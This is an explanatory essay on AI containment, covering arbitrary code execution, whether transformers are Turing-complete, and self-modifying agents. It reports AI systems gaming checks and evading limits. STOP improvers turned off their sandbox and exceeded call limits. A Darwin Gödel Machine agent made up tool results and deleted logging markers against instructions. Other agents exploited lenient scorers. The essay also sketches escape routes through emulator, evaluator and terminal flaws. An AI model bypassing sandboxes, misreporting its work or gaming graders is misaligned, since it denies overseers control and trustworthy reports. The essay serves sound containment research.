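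The row of slots resists the same attacker. Dullien lists the five changes that a flipped bit can make there, such as altering a password or altering a secret. He then argues that an attacker without the extra power could imitate each of them, or do at least as well some other way. For instance, an attacker who knows a password can withdraw the pair and store an altered one. If they don't know the password, they won't know the altered version either. The imitation takes up to 10,000 extra interactions, mostly to fill slots with dummy pairs and empty them again so that the altered pair lands in the right place. The extra power is therefore worth 10,000 guesses at most:

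P(server prints the defender's secret) ≤ (n + 10,000) / 2³²

For a short attack this is about one chance in 430,000. Dullien makes a stronger claim, that the attacker cannot gain "even a single bit", meaning the attacker cannot double the odds. The argument supports that only for attacks of at least 10,000 interactions, because in shorter ones the extra guesses can more than double a tiny chance. He also assumes that the server is secure when nobody corrupts its memory, and he leaves readers to check the list of five changes against the code.

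The result covers one flipped bit in a 45-line program, and the safe version is slower because it searches slot by slot for every request. Still, it shows that safety can depend on how a program is implemented, since both versions imitate the same intended machine and face the same attacker. They differ in which weird states a flipped bit can reach and what the program does from there. In neither version does the processor jump anywhere the programmer did not intend, so checks on jumps would not have protected the linked-list version.

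### Cases that separate the three powers

An interpreter for a universal language can restrict its programs to reading what someone types and printing text. Those programs can still compute anything. They may run forever or demand more and more memory, but the operating system can limit their running time and memory. Since the language has no instruction for opening a file, a program can open one only by exploiting a flaw in the interpreter. One commenter on Hacker News thought such an interpreter would be much easier to secure than a program that unpacks ZIP archives.

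An archive extractor can do harm even if it isn't universal. It only needs to copy and expand data, but it writes files, and the archive supplies their names as well as their contents. If the extractor doesn't check the names, a malicious archive can place a file outside the chosen folder, perhaps overwriting one the computer relies on. A malicious archive can also expand to an enormous size and fill the disk.

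Sometimes a language's authority also makes it universal. Python's pickle format saves data as a list of instructions for a small interpreter. Another commenter described this interpreter as having no branches or loops, so it is probably not universal on its own. But by default its instructions can call any Python function, including functions that run other programs. With that permission, even a weak language can do anything Python can, whereas no amount of computing power would give the read-and-print interpreter a permission it lacks.

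What counts as "outside" can change during a single attack. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, imagine a highly capable AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. It explores the game thoroughly and treats bugs as part of its world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, and the AI could do the same to set its score to the highest number the game can store, 2,147,483,647.

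The AI might stop there. But some training software copies scores into a larger format before the AI sees them, which makes a higher score possible. The AI might then look for a flaw in the software that imitates the console and use it to run code on the real computer. From there it could discover the internet and, in the paper's words, "other games of Mario suffering from low scores". This part is hypothetical.

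The AI runs arbitrary code twice in this story. The first time, it controls everything the game controls inside the emulated console, but it can't access files on the host computer. To do that, it needs a second flaw, in a different program. The first takeover already lets it mislead the researchers without leaving its sandbox, because it controls the score they use to judge how well it plays.

### What this changes in the infeasibility argument

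The second premise of the infeasibility argument is that a learner writes its procedures in a Turing-complete language. How much this matters depends on what the restriction is meant to prevent.

Branwen's examples suggest that designers will struggle to keep universality out of the learner, and keeping it out would not stop the learner from carrying out the calculations they want to prevent. Any calculation with a known limit on its length can be written in some language that is not universal. The examination board's forbidden calculator, for instance, does not need universality to solve an equation.

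A universal language does not create flaws in the host program, but following Branwen, one could argue that it makes existing flaws easier to exploit. That matters when the attack comes from a fixed file, such as a booby-trapped image, which must contain all the logic the attack needs. A capable learner can already observe what happens, think and try again, so a weaker language would take away little of this advantage. To protect the host program, the learner's designers have to assume an attacker that adapts, and reduce the weird states it can reach, including those in the learner's own software. Babcock and colleagues suggest that an AI might run arbitrary code in its own process by thinking of a number too large for part of its program to handle.

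The premise about language is almost irrelevant to preventing outside effects, which depends mainly on limiting the host's authority. An interpreter with no instructions for opening files keeps procedures away from files as long as it works correctly. If a procedure takes over the interpreter, the operating system can still refuse access, provided the interpreter never had permission to open files. This is why the attackers who built a computer inside an image decoder had to break a second barrier. Neither barrier stops a learner from misusing a permission its designers gave it deliberately, such as permission to send email.

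## Whether a general learner must run procedures it wrote itself

The infeasibility argument starts from the claims that a human-like learner must write procedures it later uses to think, and that it writes them in a Turing-complete language. A few learning methods nearly fit both claims because all they do is run programs.

### Learning by running every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs every possible program side by side and checks whatever each one produces. Short programs get more time than long ones. If a program p is ℓ(p) bits long, its share of the running time is

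2^(−ℓ(p))

A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half of that. The shares add up to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another.

If a program of ℓ bits would find the answer in t steps on its own, Levin search takes about 2^ℓ × t steps. For a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, that is about a million steps. For a 100-bit program the multiplier is about 10^30, so the method is hopeless in practice for anything complicated. It is still impressive in theory, because the multiplier depends only on the program's length and doesn't grow with the size of the problem. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) suggests that a language model could in principle run Levin search, and so tackle problems for which nobody had given it a method.

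Levin search executes arbitrary subroutines. Its designer never sees the programs beforehand, and they include every procedure anyone might want to forbid. Yet the search is harmless if the interpreter, like the read-and-print one, only lets programs calculate and propose an answer. The basic method discards each program after running it. A 2004 extension by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber keeps successful programs so that later ones can call them, which makes it closer to the learner in the infeasibility argument.

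Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, applies a similar idea to prediction. It gives a string of observations x the weight

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next symbol, Solomonoff induction compares the total weight of the programs that print a 0 next with that of the programs that print a 1. After 01010101, for example, a program that prints "01" forever is short. A program that prints "01" four times and then only zeros also has to include the number four and the switch to zeros. If that takes 10 extra bits, it has 1/1024 of the first program's weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all.

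In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which programs would carry the most weight in such a predictor. Some short programs might simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone makes important decisions using Solomonoff induction. They could then make their program's output match that person's observations, gain weight by predicting correctly for a long time, and give a false prediction when a lot depends on it.

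One objection is that the program has to specify where in its universe to read the output, and these extra bits reduce its weight. Christiano answers that an honest program also has to specify where in our universe the observations come from. The beings might even save bits by concentrating on the few predictors whose decisions matter most. Another objection is that they would need an enormous amount of computation to simulate our world well enough to predict it. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, but a practical learner has to take it into account. Beings in different universes may also want different things, so their efforts could partly cancel out. Nobody can run the predictor, so experiments can't settle the dispute.

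The thought experiment assumes a flawless interpreter, so the simulated beings never break out of it or gain access to a file or a network. They influence the outside world only when someone acts on the answer. A better sandbox wouldn't help, but a rule about which decisions may depend on the prediction would.

### Why a network with a fixed window is a finite-state machine

Neural networks don't obviously run programs. Most current language models are transformers, networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The calculation passes through a fixed number of layers, and in each one a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on earlier positions, with more weight on those that seem relevant.

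A transformer can't do much step-by-step work in a single pass through its layers, because the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the mathematical results, reports that essentially all of them place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

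A language model adds each new token to the text and reads the text again, so it can write out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain of thought. But it can read only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that this makes the model equivalent to a finite automaton, which has no memory beyond its current state. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 4,096, there are about 10^19,247 different contexts. If the model always picks the most likely token, the same full window always leads to the same continuation, so the model must eventually stop or enter a loop.

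A laptop also has a finite number of states, but its programs can use more space if someone plugs in a larger disk, with no change to the processor. A bare language model can't use anything outside its context window.

Claims that transformers are Turing-complete therefore have to relax some limit. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave an early proof. Its transformer works like Turing's clerk, except that it never erases anything. Each output records one step of the computation, and attention searches the record for the last symbol written on the current square. This requires exact fractions with any number of digits and hard attention, which uses only the best match, whereas ordinary transformers spread their attention over many positions. It also requires information about position. Pérez and colleagues show that a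 transformer without it can't tell whether a text contains an even number of a's.

Assuming unlimited digits is generous, because a single number can then hold an endless strip of squares. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that another early proof stores the Turing machine's entire state in the digits of the network's internal numbers, so the precision has to grow with the memory the computation uses. Li and Wang removed this requirement with a construction in which the weights and precision stay fixed and only the window grows. The window has to be about as long as the memory the computation needs, which can be far less than the number of steps it takes.

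Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a growing window still means a different model for longer inputs. They compare such results to a well-known theorem about electronic circuits, which says that for any computation and any input length, a large enough circuit can perform the computation, but this doesn't make any one circuit universal. Likewise, a company that sells access to a language model provides one model with one window, and that model doesn't grow when a customer sends a longer document.

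### What memory and a loop add

A fixed model becomes much more powerful when an ordinary program gives it memory and calls it repeatedly. In Schuurmans' demonstration, the model acts as the processor, and the memory is a dictionary that links names to pieces of text. The program fetches the next instruction, which is a prompt, from the dictionary and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for phrases such as "x = 1", stores these assignments in the dictionary and starts again.

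Schuurmans used this arrangement to make Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing the model's weights. The machine has at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, and if the model responds correctly to the prompt for each combination, it can carry out any number of steps. The proof therefore doesn't require understanding the model.

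In that demonstration, the surrounding program also did part of the computation, since it had to interpret the model's replies. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the dictionary with the model's own output. The model reads from the front of a long string, its reply goes to the back, and the first symbol drops off. This procedure is called a Lag system, and mathematicians have studied it since the 1960s. The model sees only two symbols at a time, but it can bring any part of the string into view by copying symbols from front to back.

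Each step removes one symbol, so a model that always adds one symbol can never make the string longer. To get unlimited memory, it must sometimes add two. Schuurmans and colleagues constructed a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules, and gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly with a single prompt.

This is not a practical way to compute. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated Turing machine's head one square left takes 200 steps, and moving it one square right takes 980,400.

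Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the system to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model follow all of them. They then tested untrained networks with random weights, training only a codebook that translates the system's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks followed every rule. They conclude that training doesn't give a language model its computing power, but makes that power accessible through ordinary language. The codebook was trained, however, so it may supply some of the computing power. Still, if an untrained network needs so little added to become universal, then knowing that a system is universal tells us very little about whether it is a general learner.

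Cui and colleagues compare what one fixed transformer can do under different ways of handling text that doesn't fit in its window.

| What the system does with long text | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | No more than a finite automaton |
| Reads from the front and adds one symbol at the back per step | Anything that needs memory in proportion to the length of the input |
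| Reads from the front and adds one or two symbols at the back per step | Anything computable |
| Reads and writes an external memory | Anything computable |

Several coding assistants use the summary method when a conversation gets too long. On its own, this method can't reliably check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because the summary can hold only a limited amount of detail.

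Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no fixed transformer with limited precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. This does not contradict the Lag system results, because the proof is about a transformer that has to take in the whole text at once. As the text grows, the rounded numbers that mark positions start to repeat, and small attention weights round down to zero. A Lag system avoids both problems by showing the model only two symbols at a time and keeping the rest outside it. Qiao and colleagues likewise prove that an agent, which they define as transformers with an outside memory, a loop and a few simple tools, can imitate any Turing machine.

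### Prompts as programs

In these systems someone had to find a prompt that turned the model into one particular machine. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, show that a single transformer can also accept the machine as part of its prompt. For every computable function f there is a prompt π such that

Γ(π followed by x) = f(x), for every x where f has a value

Here Γ is the transformer, including its chain of thought and a simple step that picks the answer out of the text. This is Turing's equation for the universal machine, with the prompt in place of the rule card. The prompt contains a program for a machine with two tapes and seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current symbol is 0, and jump if it is 1. The transformer runs the program by writing down each step.

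The proof by Qiu and colleagues shows that freezing a transformer's weights need not restrict which calculations it can do, because the text it reads can fully determine the calculation. If the model writes some of that text, as when it makes a plan and then follows it, it is running a procedure it wrote itself. The proof doesn't show that any commercial model will correctly follow every program written in its text. Qiu and colleagues set Γ's weights by hand, and the proof requires hard attention and precision that grows with the length of the computation.

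A designer who freezes the program, as proposed, could therefore freeze the weights too, and the system could still acquire new procedures as long as it can save notes and read them later.

### Learned procedures as data to a fixed evaluator

A transformer is close to the design that the infeasibility argument's author dismissed, a hand-written program with a passive database. The program that runs the transformer (the evaluator) is hand-written and fixed, and the weights are a file of numbers. For each token, the evaluator looks up a list of numbers. In each layer, it multiplies the list by tables of weights, adds the results and passes them through a few simple functions.

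This suggests an objection to the infeasibility argument. The processor never runs a network's learned procedures as instructions. If someone changed every weight in a typical transformer, the evaluator would do the same multiplications and additions in the same order, and only the results would change. (Some models use different blocks of weights for different tokens, but the blocks come from a fixed set.) No combination of weights can make the evaluator open a file, because it has no instruction for doing so. It only returns a probability for each possible next token.

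The weights are still code to the evaluator, just as a Python script is code to the Python interpreter, so a fixed evaluator guarantees little about which calculations the system will carry out. But a Python script can open files because its interpreter has a function for that, and the weights have no similar function to call.

A correct evaluator is a pure function, meaning that its result depends only on its input and that it has no other effect. Babcock and colleagues argue that it should be possible to interpret everything a highly capable AI does as a series of pure functions, and that the container should prevent any other behavior.

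The tokens then go to the harness, the ordinary program that gives a language model tools, memory and a loop to act in. The harness determines whether a token is displayed as text or used as part of a command. A model may produce identical text for a person who reads its advice and ignores it and for a harness that runs its every command.

Tools that give a system computing power often also give it authority to act. Cui and colleagues observe that if a harness can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of the transformer. A designer might add Python just to improve the model's arithmetic, but unless the designer restricts it, Python can also read files and open network connections. Schuurmans' dictionary shows that a designer can avoid this, since it made the system universal but let it affect only the dictionary's entries.

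### Flaws in the evaluator

The fixed-evaluator objection depends on the evaluator doing what its designers intended. Babcock and colleagues imagine an AI made of two components that pass data to each other. If one doesn't check the size of its input, the other could send it too much data, and the AI could then run code of its choice by "thinking certain thoughts". Their accompanying slides call this self-exploitation, where one module attacks another by "thinking a malformed thought". In their view, a system can run arbitrary code within its own process only by using a feature its designers provided for writing new modules or by exploiting a flaw that corrupts memory.

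Even a simple matrix multiplication depends on complex software. Machine-learning libraries are mostly written for speed, often in languages such as C++ that don't prevent a program from writing outside its allotted memory. These libraries rely on a driver for the graphics processor that does the arithmetic. The slides quote a former Nvidia developer who estimated in 2015 that such a driver has one to two million lines of code, plus another million for each programming interface it supports. Babcock and colleagues add that graphics processors shared memory with the host computer but lacked the protections that ordinary processors have.

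Flaws of this kind are common. The developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, have published several hundred security advisories, many about operations that read or write outside their memory when given unexpected arguments. In late 2025 the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, disclosed that a user could corrupt the program's memory by submitting a specially prepared table of numbers in place of a text prompt. The table was meant to represent a prompt in the model's internal format, so it was similar to a malformed internal state, except that it came from a user.

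It would be harder for a network to exploit its own evaluator. Most of these flaws depend on a damaged file, or on a table whose size or layout is wrong. An outsider can supply such a file or table, but a network's computation changes only the values in its tables, and a multiplication uses the same memory addresses whether a value is 3 or 3 million. The risk is higher where the software uses a calculated value as an address or a size, for instance to look up a token in a list or to choose which block of weights to use next. A designer could find those places and have the software check that each value is within its permitted range before using it. There seems to be no documented case of a model taking over its evaluator through its internal calculations alone.

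The network would also have to find the flaw, and training would reward an attack on the evaluator only if the attack improved the score. A model that can read its evaluator's source code can look for the flaw deliberately, as a human researcher would. It would still need to produce the right internal values, and no one has shown how well a model can control these. A model with tools can avoid this step by submitting a damaged file to the same software.

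Some attacks don't require a flaw in the evaluator. A terminal, the plain text window used for typing commands, treats certain sequences of characters as instructions, for instance to change a colour or move the cursor. The slides list past flaws in terminal programs that let displayed text run commands on the computer. A model could output such text, and a programmer might display it in a terminal, assuming it was harmless. The evaluator wouldn't prevent this because it processes the text only as a series of tokens.

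### What refusing arbitrary computation would cost

The claim that a learner must write its own procedures is true, but in a weaker form than its author intended. A system that handles unforeseen tasks has to store something it has learned and use it to guide later behaviour. It doesn't have to write programs in the usual sense or change the software that runs it, as systems that edit their own source code do. Its procedures can be weights, notes or a written plan, all of which are data to the processor.

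Whether a learner's language is universal depends on the learner's design. A bare transformer with a fixed window isn't universal, but adding a read-write memory and a loop makes it so. A designer could therefore prevent universality by limiting the memory, but the system would then fail on some tasks once they became long enough, including tasks as simple as comparing two strings or adding two numbers.

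Performance can suffer long before the theoretical limit. Qiao and colleagues gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with one to 30 operations. Each model tried to solve them both in a single reply and as an agent that worked out one operation at a time and stored each result. At 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agents sometimes did worse, because every extra call to the model is another chance to make a mistake. With GLM4.5-air, the agent made 126 mathematical errors, down from 341 with single replies, but replies that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

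The models made fewer mistakes when they could work in small steps and write down the results. The theorem about unlimited inputs doesn't explain this gap, since an expression with 30 operations fits easily into the window. These were fairly small models, and a stronger one might need this help only for longer problems. But designers who forbid memory and loops to prevent arbitrary computation would give up a method that people also use for calculations too long to do in their heads.

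In return, they would get very little protection against outside effects, because a learner in a correct evaluator can't reach another computer anyway unless the harness or a person provides a connection.

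## Self-modification: what is rewritten and who runs the result

A fixed evaluator gives little protection if the system can rewrite the harness around it, and many recent AI systems can. Others train on text they have written, or keep notes that change how they work later. The LessWrong commenter who called self-modification a special case of arbitrary code execution assumed that a system would have to rent a computer or exploit a security flaw to run its new version. Today the designers usually run it for the system. Whether self-modification amounts to arbitrary code execution then depends on what the system rewrites, who runs the result and with what authority.

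### Four levels of rewriting

| What the system rewrites | Who runs the new version | What the new version may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same evaluator as before | Nothing directly, since the evaluator only returns probabilities |
| Stored notes and prompts | The same model, when the harness next loads the text | Whatever the model's tools already allow |
| The harness | A language runtime such as Python | Whatever the sandbox or user account allows |
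| The runtime or operating system | The processor | Potentially everything on the machine |

In Self-Adapting Language Models, a method MIT researchers published in 2025, the model writes its own training examples, and a conventional training program uses them to adjust the model's weights. This gives the model no new authority, but training can weaken its tendency to refuse certain requests, so a designer can't rely on that tendency if the model chooses its own training material.

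Notes and prompts are easier to change, because the model only has to write text that it will read later. On a broad enough definition, even making a promise is self-modification, since someone who keeps promises will act differently afterwards. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2024), calls it a feature that language models change how they work in response to their input, but adds that this also makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so an outsider can modify the system. Some designers therefore keep part of the text fixed. In the experiments of *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), the harness reloads the same instructions at the start of every session and gives the agent no memory of earlier conversations, while the agent's improvements to its code accumulate.

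At the harness level, the system edits ordinary software. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while it runs. Other systems save the new version to disk, and a separate program starts it. Rewriting the operating system goes further. Linux lets sufficiently privileged programs load small pieces of code into the running operating system, so an AI system with that permission might change the rules its own sandbox depends on. None of the systems described below is designed to do this.

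In most of these cases the designers meant the new version to run, and it can affect only what the old one could. The comparison with arbitrary code execution is accurate when the old version was restrained only by its own code. For example, a harness may have permission to delete any file but always ask the user first. A new version that skips the question has the same operating system permissions, but it can delete files without the user's approval. The comment is therefore right about limits that the system can edit, but not about those that other software enforces.

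### The Gödel machine

One way to make self-modification safer is to let a system rewrite anything, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) worked out a design of this kind in detail in *Gödel Machines*.

1. The machine starts with an initial program p, which has two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs.
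2. The program contains axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe the hardware, the text of p itself, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function u, which assigns a number to how well things are going (for example, the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life).
3. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and divides the time among them much as Levin search does. Each of these can also propose a replacement program, called switchprog. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't get in.
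4. A checking instruction looks at the last line of the proof to see whether it is the target theorem, which has the form

u(switch to switchprog at time t) > u(keep running p at time t)

5. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine sets a switch bit from 0 to 1, waits until t and hands control to switchprog. The new program can rewrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the theorem accounts for later rewrites, because if the machine keeps running p, the proof searcher continues and may find a better replacement. So the theorem states that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

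Nobody else reviews the new program, which inherits all the authority of the old one. It can change anything except a few things the hardware reserves, such as the clock. Protection therefore depends entirely on the theorem, which is only as reliable as the axioms used to prove it.

In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the counter that marks a processor's next instruction goes up by one at every step unless the program jumps elsewhere. On real hardware, a fault such as Rowhammer could flip a bit in memory and make an axiom like this false. A proof that uses the axiom would still be valid, but it would be about a machine that differs from the real one.

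The utility function can be wrong too. In another sample axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a two-bit input is 11. If the machine finds a way to make the sensor send 11 without doing the job its designer intended, it may be able to prove that doing so is best. A proof of usefulness is a proof of safety only if the designer has written everything that matters for safety into u.

Requiring proof also rules out many good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some improvements. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But programmers improve software all the time without proof, by trying a change and seeing whether it helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding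 a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained, and they consider it impossible in practice to prove which will happen.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A further difficulty arises when the replacement program will also act on proofs. Suppose a machine that reasons from a set of axioms A is considering a faster successor that reasons from A too. The successor will prove things that the machine has not yet thought of and act on them. To approve it in general, the machine would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true. It would need to prove, for every statement φ,

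if A proves φ, then φ

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the machine could use this line to prove that A is consistent, because it can prove that 0 does not equal 1 and would conclude that A never proves 0 = 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem (1955) extends this result by showing that A can prove the line only for statements φ that it can already prove. The machine can therefore confirm the successor's conclusions only one at a time, after reaching each one itself, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

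The designer could give the machine an extra axiom that everything A proves is true. The machine could then trust a successor that uses A, but not one that also has the extra axiom. Each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem already covers all later rewrites, because the utility function counts their effects. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and the machine can expect them to be good mainly because it will have proved that they are. So even this simple case seems to need the trust in its own proofs that Löb's theorem rules out, unless the axioms provide it otherwise. The optimality theorem itself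 assumes that the axioms A are consistent, which the designer can assume from outside but the machine can't prove.

Some rewrites avoid the problem because their value doesn't depend on future proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine is partway through a long set-up phase in a world where pressing a lever always gives a reward. It can prove that it should stop setting up and press the lever. This is a much more modest goal than building a machine that keeps improving its own reasoning.

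### Changing first and testing afterwards

In practice researchers have replaced the proof with a test. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself:

I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

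Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average score that an improver's programs get on a set of tasks. The system may rewrite the improver, but the language model and the tasks stay the same.

With GPT-4 as the language model, an improver developed on one kind of problem also beat the original on five others. Its score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a well-known type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to places. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse on average, and only 12% of the runs gained three per cent or more. A self-modifying system that relies on tests can damage itself, because an improver that does well on the tasks may still be bad at rewriting improvers.

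Zelikman and colleagues also added a sandbox, which the improver could turn on or off through a setting in its own code. They then generated 10,000 new improvers with each model and searched the text for code that seemed likely to run outside the sandbox. They found signs of such code in 0.42% of GPT-4's improvers and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. An explicit warning didn't help. The rates with the warning were 0.46% and 0.17%, differences small enough to be chance. The reason given in the code comments for bypassing the sandbox was typically efficiency.

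The models are old and the rates are low, but the loop can select for even a rare behaviour. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on how often an improver could call the language model, most of the early improvers stayed within them anyway. The few that exceeded the limits scored better, so the selection process favoured them, which can happen without any model wanting more resources.

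Later systems apply the same idea to a whole coding agent. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues presented in 2025, solves programming problems and edits its own code. Zhang and colleagues liken this approach to hill climbing, because it pursues immediate gains and may get stuck when every small change makes things worse.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. In each round it picks a parent, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later descendant may score better.

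After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the real programming tasks in SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a multi-language benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models were frozen, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19% to 59.5%. The agents ran in sandboxes with a time limit and could not change the model, the archive or the method for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the main experiments.

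A side experiment went less well. The model sometimes made up the results of tools it had never used, such as a list of tests that had supposedly passed, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop this. To measure progress, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and a scoring function checked the model's own text for imitations of those markers. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring function had nothing to detect. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide it.

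### Self-rewriting harnesses in 2026

By 2026 a common approach was to let an agent rewrite its harness and keep only the edits that pass a test. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that this raised the score of one model, GLM-5, from 46.1% to 57.0%. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent can rewrite all the source code that runs it, along with its instructions, tools and notes. But a fixed interface beneath that code calls the model, executes the agent's commands and records everything. A new harness can send different commands, but they can only run through the interface.

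Other designs allow edits only to certain parts of the code, both for safety and because agents that rewrite whole files tend to break them, as *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) explains. Self-modification can also add restrictions. One of the most useful changes these systems keep discovering is a rule that prevents the agent from declaring a task finished until it has checked the result.

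*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) provides the most extensive record of a system changing itself outside a benchmark. The agent's tools, prompts and core code are in one repository, and every change to them must pass review by several language models. The software fingerprints each proposed change before and after the review, so the agent can't get one version approved and then install another. One copy of the agent, called Hope, ran for 161 days and talked to about 3,600 people. It made 1,085 changes to itself, and the reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of its attempts. After people complained that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced and fixed the fault.

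Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe this score as the best reported result. Self-modification was turned off during the test, and they give no score for the same agent before it began to modify itself, so readers can't tell how much the changes helped.

The paper reports that the agent never resisted a shutdown. It also describes a problem with the agent's authority during another benchmark, where the agent had inherited its operator's home folder and could leave files on the operator's actual desktop without any self-modification. The harness relied on folder naming conventions to keep the agent's files separate, but the operating system did not enforce them.

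Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a system for research problems whose answers a program can check. It has an editable part, the genome, which holds its prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure for proposing changes. A separate part, the kernel, holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. (This kernel is an ordinary program and has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.)

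A proposed change to the genome may touch at most 12 files. The kernel tests the changed system on two sets of tasks, one of which was not used to develop the change. It accepts the change only if neither score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the previous cost. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, since such a large jump may well be a sign of cheating.

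Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached this test. It was four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, such as not repeating searches already covered in earlier notes. The score on the first set of tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, which is within the noise, and the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. Ganesan reports four results that beat published records in quantum information, but the original version of the system produced all of them. He says there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

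### A kernel the system cannot edit

All of these systems keep something fixed, but Ganesan is the most explicit about what that should be. The genome should hold whatever an agent may legitimately want to change, while the kernel should hold whatever would let the agent change its own grade. If a proposed edit alters even one byte of a kernel file, the kernel rejects it before any testing. The agents' sandboxes also don't contain the kernel's files or its credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to other services).

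The byte-for-byte rule is attractive because a program can compare two files without analyzing what they do. Deciding whether an edit to the genome is harmful would require predicting what the new code will do, and Rice's theorem limits how far any program can do that.

Still, a grader that nobody can edit may be a bad grader. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. In a task to design the smallest neural network that could add numbers, one agent claimed to have cut its network to a single parameter, but it had only turned four other parameters into constants, which the scorer didn't count. In a search for planets, another agent submitted hundreds of doubtful signals because the scorer put no limit on the credit for them. Both agents had described the loophole in their notes or final message, so reading those would have been an easy way to catch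 it.

Ganesan admits that his hidden tests were only as good as the scoring programs he had written, and that two of these remained exploitable for a full round before he fixed them. In a later run, an agent wrote the task, including its scoring rule, and other agents and the kernel checked it. The aim was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, but the rule rewarded more comparisons, so a design that beat the record would have scored worse than the design it came from. None of the checks detected the error, although no agent found a better design.

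A kernel can also receive bad evidence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, the agent could not access the scoring function, but it could edit the code that produced the markers used for scoring. Ganesan's kernel avoids this weakness by recording the agents' tool calls itself and never relying on their account of what they ran.

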